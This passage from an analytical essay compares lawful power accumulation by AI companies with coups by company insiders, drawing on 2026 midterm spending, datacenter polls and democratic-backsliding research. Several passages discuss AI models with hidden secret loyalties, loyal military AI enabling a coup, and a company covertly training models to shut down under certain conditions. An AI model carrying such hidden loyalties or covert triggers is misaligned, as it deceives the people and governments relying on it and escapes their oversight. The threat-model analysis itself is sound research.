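Timing affects which of these the country gets. Laws about suppliers and mergers take years, and Congress can pass them calmly only while the company is still replaceable. If Congress waits until an emergency, the fastest tools will be the president's, and judges will be reluctant to interfere. In April 2026 the appeals court declined to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

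## Would the company ruin its own reputation?

Even if judges and officials are slow to restrain a company, it still has to keep its customers, staff and investors. Skeptics argue that these people would abandon a frontier developer caught trying to seize power, and that fear of losing them would stop its leaders from trying. If a test exposed a secret loyalty in the company's model, as in Davidson's "GPT-7" example, a hospital or bank using the model could no longer trust any of its work. Engineers would leave for competitors, and the share price would collapse.

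The same people have much less reason to leave a company that gains power lawfully, because each step has an ordinary business purpose. Suppose a tax office moves its casework to the company's AI. Taxpayers get their refunds sooner in the first year. It may take ten years to become apparent that no later government can easily replace the supplier, and this drawback affects the public as a whole, so no single customer has a grievance. Investors will probably welcome the contract, since a customer is worth more if it cannot leave. Employees who own shares also gain.

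People can still dislike what a company does openly, and in 2025 and 2026 they often did.

### How long do customers and staff stay angry?

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users found warm and friendly, with GPT-5. So many people complained that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, but it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Customers did reverse a company's decision, but only for six months and to keep a product they missed.

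Two weeks after that withdrawal, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just as the government was blacklisting Anthropic. The app tracker Sensor Tower found that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. Within days Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added contract language against surveillance of Americans. One day of deletions doesn't show how many people stayed away. But these customers objected to a lawful government contract and got part of it changed. They also had a good alternative, which they might not have if one company got far ahead of the others.

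In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, by which time several competitors were working with the military. The protest had restrained Google for almost seven years, but a company trying to gain power gradually might be able to wait that long.

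### What AI money bought in the midterms

Voters were harder on the AI industry than customers had been. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

Two networks with opposite aims led the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in that network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, but that Anthropic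 prohibited spending its own donations on elections.

Gage used a different tracker and put total AI spending at $72.3 million. Groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million, and groups that want lighter ones spent $27.9 million. The $44.4 million includes spending by campaigners who are hostile to AI companies and raise money from teachers' unions and technology workers.

Cryptocurrency groups accounted for $170 million of the $250 million that the crypto and AI industries spent in total, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. The day after the election, White reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by either industry had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races, but about $64 million of that was crypto money in the Ohio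 Senate race, so the total is weak evidence of how AI money performed.

The most expensive fight over AI was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. Bores lost after Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million in opposition and Public First spent about $15 million in support.

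Leading the Future had got rid of a prominent opponent, but the winner, Micah Lasher, was not clearly an ally. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In a victory speech that Fortune (2026) quoted, he told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Bores later said that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue, and *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) came to a similar conclusion.

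The next table shows AI money in some of the more competitive general-election races, using figures from Sataua, Gage and White. Some of the money went into primaries for the same seats.

| Race | AI group | Position | Spending | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | For Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | For Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
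| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First | For Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | For Rhett Marques (Republican) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | Against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Won |
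| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | For Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Won |
| Maine, Michigan and Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group | For three Republicans | About $2 million | Lost all three |

The South Carolina figure is the highest of several estimates, and federal filings show $3.2 million. Gage says Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. That is true only if the Florida seat, which Moskowitz held by five points, doesn't count as competitive.

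Voters were punishing Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the election results alone don't show that voters were punishing the AI industry. Public First's results help to separate the two explanations because it backed pro-regulation candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, as one would expect if party mattered much more than AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also thinks that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and datacenters a crucial or major factor, but a voter can call several issues major and still choose by party.

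Win rates can mislead in the other direction, because a group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, the largest crypto network, told an industry newsletter that it succeeded in about 92 per cent of its races. White found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Such spending rarely changes a result, but it may win the goodwill of someone who is sure to be in Congress. The industry may therefore have gained more influence than its defeats in close races suggest.

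### How the industry's political groups responded

Sledge analysed campaign records for The Intercept and found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

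A group that worries about its image can also make its spending harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that The Intercept found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. If it did, the spending would not be an example of lawful accumulation of power.

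A company can lawfully draw less attention to its political spending by running advertisements about other issues. In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups ran advertisements that promised to oppose President Trump and seldom mentioned their own industries. Fortune (2026) reported that the spending still became a major controversy. Voters could find out who was paying, and rival candidates had an incentive to tell them.

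In South Carolina, the industry's money was used against the candidate it was meant to help. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes a television advertisement that told voters datacenters were "bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". Andrews won by more than four points in a state that normally votes Republican. The national swing to the Democrats must have helped her, so nobody can say how many votes the nickname won. But other candidates may now hesitate before accepting the industry's help, and Hashim expects members of Congress to fear its super PACs less.

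### Opposition to datacenters

Americans object more strongly to AI datacenters than to AI in general. In March 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten opposed an AI datacenter in their area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). A Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 77 per cent worried that datacenters would raise electricity costs.

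The most useful survey for judging the reputation argument is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), because its researchers asked the same questions twice, four months apart. Opposition to local datacenters rose from 49 per cent in the spring to 61 per cent in the summer. The summer figure is lower than Gallup's partly because Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed construction. Opinions about AI itself hardly changed. The share who expected it to harm the country over the next decade went from 42 to 39 per cent, a difference within the margin of error, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent.

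In November, voters went against datacenters in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. These results are better evidence of voters' views on AI than the congressional races, because people were voting on a building rather than a candidate with a party label. But they come only from places where somebody cared enough to put a measure on the ballot. Hashim reported a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45 per cent of the new datacenter capacity planned in the United States.

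Bans on that scale would slow the industry's growth more than any resignation or consumer boycott has. They could also leave companies that already have large datacenters with fewer competitors, because newcomers would find it harder to build their own.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, AI executives argued publicly over whether people should ever let superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, make important decisions for them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. Mills linked this view to remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want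 to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had already rejected a "handover" of society, and Altman had said that people should have agency over the future. According to Mills, some AI leaders were privately frustrated because they feared that talk of giving up control was feeding the backlash.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he argued AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished between AI that governs a society, which he opposes, and AI that completes a task such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that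 Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Public opinion affects what executives say. Six days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei took less than a day to reject a view that some of his staff apparently hold. Its effect on what companies do is harder to find. Amodei accused his competitors of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). One can also ask whether Anthropic is doing anything different. Amodei says that AI may need limits on how far it develops its own successors, but Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September and is speeding up work on the next model.

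If the dispute worried investors, it didn't worry them for long. Anthropic's shares dipped below their offer price that day, after an already unsteady first week. By 4 December they were about 45 per cent above that price.

A promise of human control also doesn't specify which humans will have it. If a company's executives directed obedient AI systems that did most of a government's work, the promise would be kept even though the public was not in control. Amodei's wording is stricter because it requires democratic processes, and critics could hold him to it later. But a government so dependent on the company that it had little choice could still approve each contract through a proper democratic process.

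### Do people object to power or to its side effects?

The polls suggest that people react most strongly to harms they can see or easily imagine. Annenberg asked whether AI would have a positive or negative effect in 13 areas and subtracted the negative answers from the positive ones. Privacy scored −63, children's safety online −50, and jobs −46. The effectiveness of government services scored −7, the mildest negative result. Officials would come to depend on an AI supplier for these services, so the public is fairly relaxed about one of the main routes to lawful control.

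People sometimes object to corporate power itself. In 2024 Pew Research Center found that 78 per cent of Americans thought social media companies had too much power and influence in politics, up from 72 per cent in 2020. Gage describes a faction of campaigners, the "AI populists", whose main complaint is about who controls AI. All ten candidates they tried to defeat in the general election lost, though most were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans.

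The slogan "Data Center Darline" worked because it linked voters' dislike of datacenters to the millions of dollars the industry had paid to help a particular senator. A campaigner would find it much harder to write an advertisement about a tax office that can no longer change its software supplier, because the contract has no obvious victim and most voters will notice only that their refunds arrive sooner.

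People therefore turn against a powerful company when someone can connect its power to a sum of money, a politician and a harm they already resent. A company could avoid much of this backlash by paying for its own electricity, building datacenters far from towns and staying out of elections. It could then keep winning government contracts with little opposition. The reputation argument largely fails for a careful company like this, though it holds for careless or conspicuous ones.

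A very good reputation can even help a company gain power. Officials who worry about AI will look for a developer they consider responsible, and may give it work they would refuse a reckless competitor. This could happen even if the company's concern for safety were entirely sincere, as Anthropic's may well be. Stronger regulation would restrain Anthropic too, and Lasher's speech shows that a politician can support AI safety without feeling indebted to the company that paid to promote it. But people will object less to each new contract the more they trust the company.

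### When people cannot do without the product

Customers can punish a company only by leaving, which becomes harder as they come to depend on it. Social media companies kept growing even though most Americans thought they were too powerful. Between early 2020 and early 2024, the number of people worldwide using at least one of Meta's apps each day rose from about 2.4 billion to 3.2 billion.

Dependence may also make people more tolerant. In the Annenberg survey, 54 per cent of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of those who used it most. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences in party, age, education and income. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who already like it may use it more, and it is hard to tell which from a survey of this kind.

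Opposition to datacenters was almost the same among non-users (64 per cent) and heavy users (60 per cent). A person can rely on ChatGPT every day and still vote against a nearby datacenter. Unlike customers, voters can restrain a company without giving up its product, as long as the restraint leaves the product working. They would not have this advantage in a vote to shut down a system that ran the hospitals.

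Voters also have to stay angry until Congress passes a law. Hashim expects a strong AI bill to pass in early 2027, because Democrats will control both houses and companies have begun to soften their opposition. President Trump would still have to sign it. Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and says it is already preparing for 2028.

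## Does the lawful route deserve more concern than a coup?

If Congress passes a strong AI law, it will restrain people who have committed no crime. A defender of the companies can object that these people have made no power grab either. Unions, newspapers and car makers all try to influence governments. A company that wins a contract with the best product has taken nothing from anyone, and the officials who signed the contract answer to voters. If such conduct counts as a power grab, politicians could accuse any successful firm they disliked of one.

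The objection is right that most of what AI companies do is ordinary influence, and that "grab" can be the wrong word, because a company can end up with control that nobody tried to take. But the public could lose its say over important decisions whether or not anyone intended it. To compare the lawful route with a coup, we first need a way to tell when ordinary influence has become control.

### When does influence become control?

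One standard is whether the public can still undo the company's gains. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, uses this standard when it describes the extreme case as an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Suppose a party wins an election after promising to end the government's reliance on a company. If it can keep that promise within one term, with consequences its own voters will accept, the company has influence but not control. This standard doesn't require proof of what the company's leaders intended. Officials could partly test whether the reliance is reversible by running an agency on another supplier's model for a week.

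No government could give up electricity within four years, yet electricity companies don't rule the country. Congress was able to break up their owners after 1935 because the power stations kept running. The public therefore needs to be able to replace whoever controls an AI system, even if people can no longer do without AI. This standard is too lenient in one respect, because a company can do a lot of harm before anyone reverses its gains.

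Consent is a second possible standard. Voters have in a sense agreed to each contract, because an elected government signs it, but agreeing to ten contracts one at a time is different from agreeing to the power they add up to. Agreement also means little once refusing would do too much damage. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. Hume wrote that one might as well claim that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he does not jump into the sea.

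People can also consent in exchange for wealth. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that AI might make owners of capital so rich that they would not object to losing political power, even if their children would have no political rights. The children have no say in that bargain, and neither do people abroad whose governments rent an American model. But consent alone is too strict a standard, because nobody asked the public to consent to the car or the internet.

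The third standard comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person can be unfree without suffering any interference. In his account, one party dominates another if it could interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to respect the other's interests. The usual example is a slave whose kind master never gives a cruel order. The slave still depends on the master's goodwill and has good reason to flatter him.

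An AI company with an excellent reputation could be in the position of the kind master. If it could double its prices or withdraw from a ministry, and nobody could stop it or take over the work, it would dominate the ministry however well it behaved, and officials would take care not to annoy it. Pettit's standard applies equally to a president who controls an AI lab without any check from Congress or the courts. The standard is harder to apply to small amounts of power, since every landlord and employer has some.

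| Case | Could the public reverse it within one term? | Did those affected consent? | Could the company act against them unchecked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer with several equal rivals wins a government contract | Yes | Yes, through elected officials | No |
| A regulated company is the only local supplier of electricity | Yes, by replacing the owner | Partly | No, because a regulator limits its prices |
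| A well-behaved AI supplier becomes irreplaceable | No | To each contract, but not to the result | Yes |
| A company carries out a coup | Probably not | No | Yes |

The objection that lawful influence is ordinary politics holds for the developer with rivals and the electricity company, but not for the irreplaceable supplier. The supplier has done nothing wrong and deserves no punishment, but citizens still have good reason to want its position changed. Of the three standards, domination best explains what is wrong with that position, and reversibility is the easiest to check.

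### How do democracies usually fall?

No AI company has taken over a state, so the nearest evidence comes from political scientists' long records of democracies that soldiers overthrew or elected leaders dismantled.

For most of the period since the Second World War, working democracies usually fell to coups, according to Political Violence at Glance's *The Anatomy of Backsliding*. But *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) found that a democracy's chance of facing a coup attempt was significantly lower than in the 1960s. The chance of a successful coup fell almost to zero in the early 2000s, then rose slightly.

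Rich democracies have been safer still. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Turkey may since have become an exception, but its elected government, rather than a coup, damaged its democracy.

A long record without successful coups still leaves room for a small risk of one in any rich country, even before AI reduces the number of helpers that plotters need. If something has never happened in n trials, statisticians often use 3/n as a rough upper limit on its probability. Suppose 30 rich democracies have each gone 50 years without a successful coup. That makes 1,500 country-years, so the limit for each country is 0.2 per cent a year, or about 2 per cent a decade.

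Elected leaders now do much of the damage to democracy, through a gradual process that Forethought calls an executive coup and Bermeo calls "executive aggrandizement". In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party passed more than 500 laws in its first two years in power. A 2010 referendum let the president choose 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges, and after a 2014 law the government removed more than 3,000 judges within six months.

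Like Fearon, Bermeo thinks small steps rarely lead to mass protests. Most voters find the membership of an electoral commission too obscure to protest about. Judges and journalists do protest, but the government can dismiss them as special interests.

Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg counted these declines in a January 2025 policy brief for V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that measures democracy worldwide. They found 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, 64 of them after 1993. Nearly half of today's democracies had at least one decline in those last 30 years. Some of the declines were coups, but recent ones have often been gradual and outwardly legal. Wealth protects democracies less against these gradual declines than against coups. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* puts American democracy back at its 1965 level.

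Bermeo argues that ambitious politicians switched to methods that are harder to punish because foreign governments began to cut off aid after coups and election monitors got better at catching fraud. She quotes a diplomat who said that "only amateurs steal elections on election-day". Anyone who defends only against coups should worry that better defences could likewise encourage an ambitious executive to seek power lawfully instead.

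### How often do countries recover?

Nord and Lindberg found that about 80 per cent of declines that began in democracies led to breakdown, meaning the country became an autocracy. But 46 per cent of all these declines ended with democracy restored after a breakdown. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) also included declines in countries that were already autocracies, and found a higher rate of reversal in recent decades.

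Other researchers are much less optimistic. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, counted a recovery only if the country kept its restored level of democracy for at least five years. Since 1994 only Mali and Malawi had met that standard, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, also found few full recoveries.

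| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Declines that began in democracies, 1900–2023 | 46 per cent reversed after a breakdown |
| V-Dem | Breakdowns of democracy, 1994–2023 | 54 per cent reversed |
| Nord and colleagues | Declines in all countries, about 1993–2022 | 70 per cent reversed |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Restored democracies since 1994 | Nearly 90 per cent did not last five years |
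| Somer and McCoy | 25 countries where democracy eroded after 1990 | Four recovered |

The figures differ mainly because the researchers define recovery differently. Nord and colleagues count it as a reversal when a country goes from a mild autocracy to a harsh one and back. Bianchi and colleagues object that in 36 of the 68 episodes between 1900 and 2022 in which a country returned to roughly its earlier level of democracy, the country was not a democracy before or after. Their stricter definition is more useful for judging whether the public gets its power back for good.

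Bianchi and colleagues also explain why recoveries fail. Defeated leaders leave loyal officials behind, as in Poland, where the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed reforms after the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023. Their successors may also like the powers they inherit. Maithripala Sirisena became president of Sri Lanka in 2015 by defeating Mahinda Rajapaksa and promising to limit the presidency. Three years later, he tried to make Rajapaksa prime minister.

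How quickly opponents stop a decline matters a great deal. V-Dem found that in the successful cases, opponents stopped the decline after about four years on average and reversed it after about six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down had returned to its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years.

Coups have not been easy to reverse either. Bermeo followed 12 successful coups in democracies between 1990 and 2012 in which the coup leaders promised new elections. Haiti's elected president was restored only after a foreign intervention. The other countries held elections after delays of five months to more than six years. The plotters or their preferred candidates won half of the elections that Western observers considered acceptable, and only Lesotho later became substantially freer.

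Bermeo still prefers slow erosion to sudden collapse, because erosion is less likely to be violent and opponents can win power back while some real elections remain. One of Bermeo's examples was Venezuela, where the opposition won a large majority in the legislature in 2015. But over the next two years the government stripped that legislature of most of its power.

### Do these figures apply to a company?

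Unlike a president, a company has no public office to abuse, no popular mandate and no power to appoint judges, so the share of democracies that have declined since 1994 would be far too high an estimate of how often a company will gain control. An independent judiciary would also probably survive a company's rise. V-Dem considers judicial independence one of the main reasons that countries recover, but the courts would protect the company's rights as well as the public's.

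Elections should survive too, since a company on the lawful path doesn't attack them as a president eroding democracy does to stay in office. But voters couldn't remove an AI supplier the way Polish voters could remove the party that had done the damage. A new government would inherit the company's AI, just as Poland's new ministers inherited the Tribunal, and might want to keep the AI if it made governing cheaper and easier.

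V-Dem's ten-year limit is a useful warning for governments that depend on a company, although the exact number may not apply to them. Over a decade, civil servants who can do the work without the company's system retire, and their successors have never done it that way. In Bermeo's and V-Dem's records, gradual loss of public control is more common than a coup in rich countries, and it often lasts. These records cannot show how much control a company would gain.

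### The two routes compared

| | Coup by company insiders | Lawful accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Very low today, but higher if AI can replace human helpers | Higher for control over some decisions, uncertain for control over most |
| Severity | Very high, because a few people control the armed forces | Usually lower, since control may stop at the company's own taxes and regulation |
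| Reversibility | Poor if loyal AI has replaced soldiers who might change sides | Good at first, then worse as dependence grows |
| Warning time | Perhaps none, if a hidden loyalty goes undetected | Years, but the warnings are ambiguous |
| Ease of prevention | Specific safeguards that few people would openly oppose | Broad rules that companies can lawfully fight and that may also hold back useful products |

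The difference in severity depends partly on who ends up in charge. Hadshar argues that people willing to seize power are more likely to be cruel or extremely selfish. Small groups with unchecked power have committed many of history's worst atrocities. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Someone who gained control by building a popular product might be a better ruler, but unchecked power could corrupt them too.

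A small group that gained control lawfully might leave most people rich and free to complain, but those people would have lost their say over the future. Hadshar considers this a serious harm even under a kind ruler, partly because a small group is more likely to make its own moral blind spots permanent.

AI could make both kinds of control last longer than in the past. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did the work and the fighting, and AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler died. A regime with no foreign rivals would also avoid the pressure that destroyed Nazi Germany and helped bring down the Soviet Union. But Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she distrusts claims that anything will last forever. A coup would bring these dangers sooner, because the plotters would already have loyal military AI and could abolish the courts and elections that still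 exist on the lawful route.

### A worked example

One way to combine these factors is to multiply them:

expected lasting harm = P × H × R

P is the probability that someone gains control by that route over a given period, H is the harm if the control becomes permanent, and R is the chance that nobody reverses it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Coup | Lawful accumulation |
|---|---|---|
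| Probability (P) | 1% | 5% |
| Harm if permanent (H) | 100 | 40 |
| Chance of no reversal (R) | 80% | 50% |
| Expected lasting harm | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The lawful route comes out slightly worse here, although it does less than half as much harm and is easier to reverse. The two are equal when the lawful route has a probability of

1% × (100 × 0.8) ÷ (40 × 0.5) = 4%

The lawful route therefore deserves more concern than a coup if it is more than four times as likely. That threshold depends on the assumptions about the lawful route. The next table shows the threshold under different assumptions, with the numbers for a coup held fixed.

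| Chance that nobody reverses lawful control | Harm of 10 | Harm of 40 | Harm of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 16 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 8.9 times | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |

A 50 per cent chance of no reversal is close to V-Dem's figure for recent breakdowns, and 90 per cent is closer to what Bianchi and colleagues found. Moving from the first to the second lowers the middle column from 4 to 2.2. The size of the harm matters more than this choice. In the middle row, a company that controls little beyond its own regulation (a harm of 10) would have to be 16 times as likely to succeed as a coup, while one that controls nearly everything (80) would have to be only twice as likely. Settling the comparison therefore requires finding out how far lawful control could extend, which is also the least studied part.

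The formula counts takeovers that are later reversed as harmless, which understates their harm. But if each one did a tenth as much harm as a takeover that lasts, the break-even ratio would fall only from 4 to 3.7.

Deciding where to put effort also requires an estimate of how much of the risk that effort would remove. Suppose a programme to test models for secret loyalties cut the risk of a coup by a third, and equally expensive work on government contracts cut the lawful risk by a tenth. The testing would prevent about 0.27 units of expected harm, and the work on contracts would prevent 0.10. The lawful route could therefore deserve more concern even if the next dollar would do more good when spent on preventing coups.

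### Where researchers disagree

Davidson has concentrated on coups, although Hadshar says he also takes economics and people's ability to understand events seriously. Hadshar first wrote a profile of AI-enabled coups for 80,000 Hours, then changed its subject to extreme power concentration because she had come to care more about causes other than coups and thought the word "coup" would make it harder to build a broad coalition.

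Hadshar expects the causes to reinforce one another, and suspects that power grabs will often come at the end of a long process, when today's plans for protecting the government may no longer apply. But Hadshar tentatively agreed with Qureshi's suggestion that people who deliberately seek power are more worrying than impersonal economic forces, and said that such people would probably be involved.

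Hadshar's worry about deliberate actors is a reason to take both routes more seriously, but it does not make a coup the main danger. A person who deliberately seeks power can do so lawfully, and a careful executive would notice that the lawful route carries no risk of prison. Bermeo's evidence suggests that such people will move to whichever route is less well guarded.

Hadshar gives several reasons why power might stay distributed without any special effort. AI may be less powerful than many people expect, or may speed up its own development only a little, so that no company gets far ahead. Existing regulation may be enough to spread the gains. People who doubt that AI will do what they want may use less of it, and plotters may fear that their own AI will turn on them.

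Most of these reasons help more against a coup by company insiders than against lawful accumulation. Such a coup probably requires a large technical lead and an AI that the plotters trust completely, whereas a company can win contracts with a small lead and an AI that is good at its job. Regulation is the exception, since it could restrain the lawful route directly.

The strongest reason for optimism, which Davidson gave, is that almost everyone with power today would lose from a takeover. Hadshar doubts this is enough, because rich and powerful people have not united against other dangers that threaten them all. They may be preoccupied with a war or mass unemployment, and may find it hard to tell ordinary corporate influence from the start of a permanent loss of power.

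In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts placed centralisation of power among the five most severe risks. Even with practical safeguards, they gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a catastrophe could mean as little as $100 billion in losses, and the experts did not separate coups from lawful routes or companies from governments. The survey therefore supports paying attention to centralisation of power, but it does not show whether the lawful route is worse than a coup.

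Researchers may be able to partly avoid choosing between the two routes. Hadshar favours measures that help against several routes, such as giving courts, legislators and investigative journalists access to very good AI. Measures aimed at one route can weaken protection against another. For example, a company might secretly train its models to shut down if a government used them to seize power. Testing for hidden loyalties would remove that protection along with the dangerous loyalties.

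### When lawful gains make a coup easier

Treating the lawful route and a coup as separate understates the danger of the lawful route, because power gained lawfully can make a coup easier. A company that runs the army's security systems has the access that plotters need, and it may have won that access in a fair competition. Money and grateful officials would also help plotters.

Another invented example shows by how much. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a company gains great power lawfully, and that one in ten such companies then carries out a successful coup. Without such power, the chance of a coup is 0.5 per cent. The total risk is

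(5% × 10%) + (95% × 0.5%) = 0.975%

If a government used rules on contracts and mergers to block the lawful route, the risk of a coup would fall by almost half, to 0.5 per cent.

But a company that already gets what it wants has less reason to risk a coup. The executives in the Apex scenario could seize control but don't bother. A coup becomes more tempting if they expect to lose their position, perhaps because a party that has promised to break up the company is about to win an election. The danger of a coup may therefore be greatest when the public tries to take back power.

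This is another reason to act early. While the company is replaceable, a forced sale or a lost contract is a business setback that its leaders can survive. Later, they might have the means to resist by force and much more to lose. A government that acts late would be wise to secure its military systems before announcing a break-up.

### If AI progress is very fast

If AI went from today's abilities to far beyond human ones within a few months, a company would have little time to accumulate power lawfully, and a coup would become the greater worry. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a company could secretly build a robot army only after a very large intelligence explosion. She expects many of the economic changes to come late and gradually, and thinks manipulating public understanding also takes time to work.

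The comparison therefore depends on how likely such a rapid change is. Suppose the harm and the chance of reversal are the same as before, and the probabilities are as follows (again, all invented).

| | Fast progress | Slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a coup | 3% | 0.25% |
| Probability of lawful control | 1% | 6% |
| Expected lasting harm from a coup | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Expected lasting harm from lawful control | 0.2 | 1.2 |

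If q is the chance of fast progress, a coup deserves more concern when

2.4q + 0.2(1 − q) > 0.2q + 1.2(1 − q)

which is true when q is greater than about 31 per cent. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than not should worry more about coups, and someone who gives it one chance in ten should worry more about lawful accumulation. Two people could agree about every company and every law and still rank the routes differently.

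Earlier lawful gains would still matter in a fast transition. The company that entered it with the army's contracts and the most computing power would have a head start, whether it wanted to stage a coup or just to be indispensable. A frightened government might also give a company sweeping authority in a single emergency law, which would fall between the two routes because it would be legal but not gradual.

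Very slow progress would also make the lawful route safer. Hadshar said that if change continued at its usual pace, she would expect human institutions to respond in time, though she doubts change will stay that slow. Lawful accumulation is therefore most dangerous at speeds in between. A company then has time to sign contracts and make others depend on it, but AI changes so much between elections that voters are always judging a situation that no longer exists.
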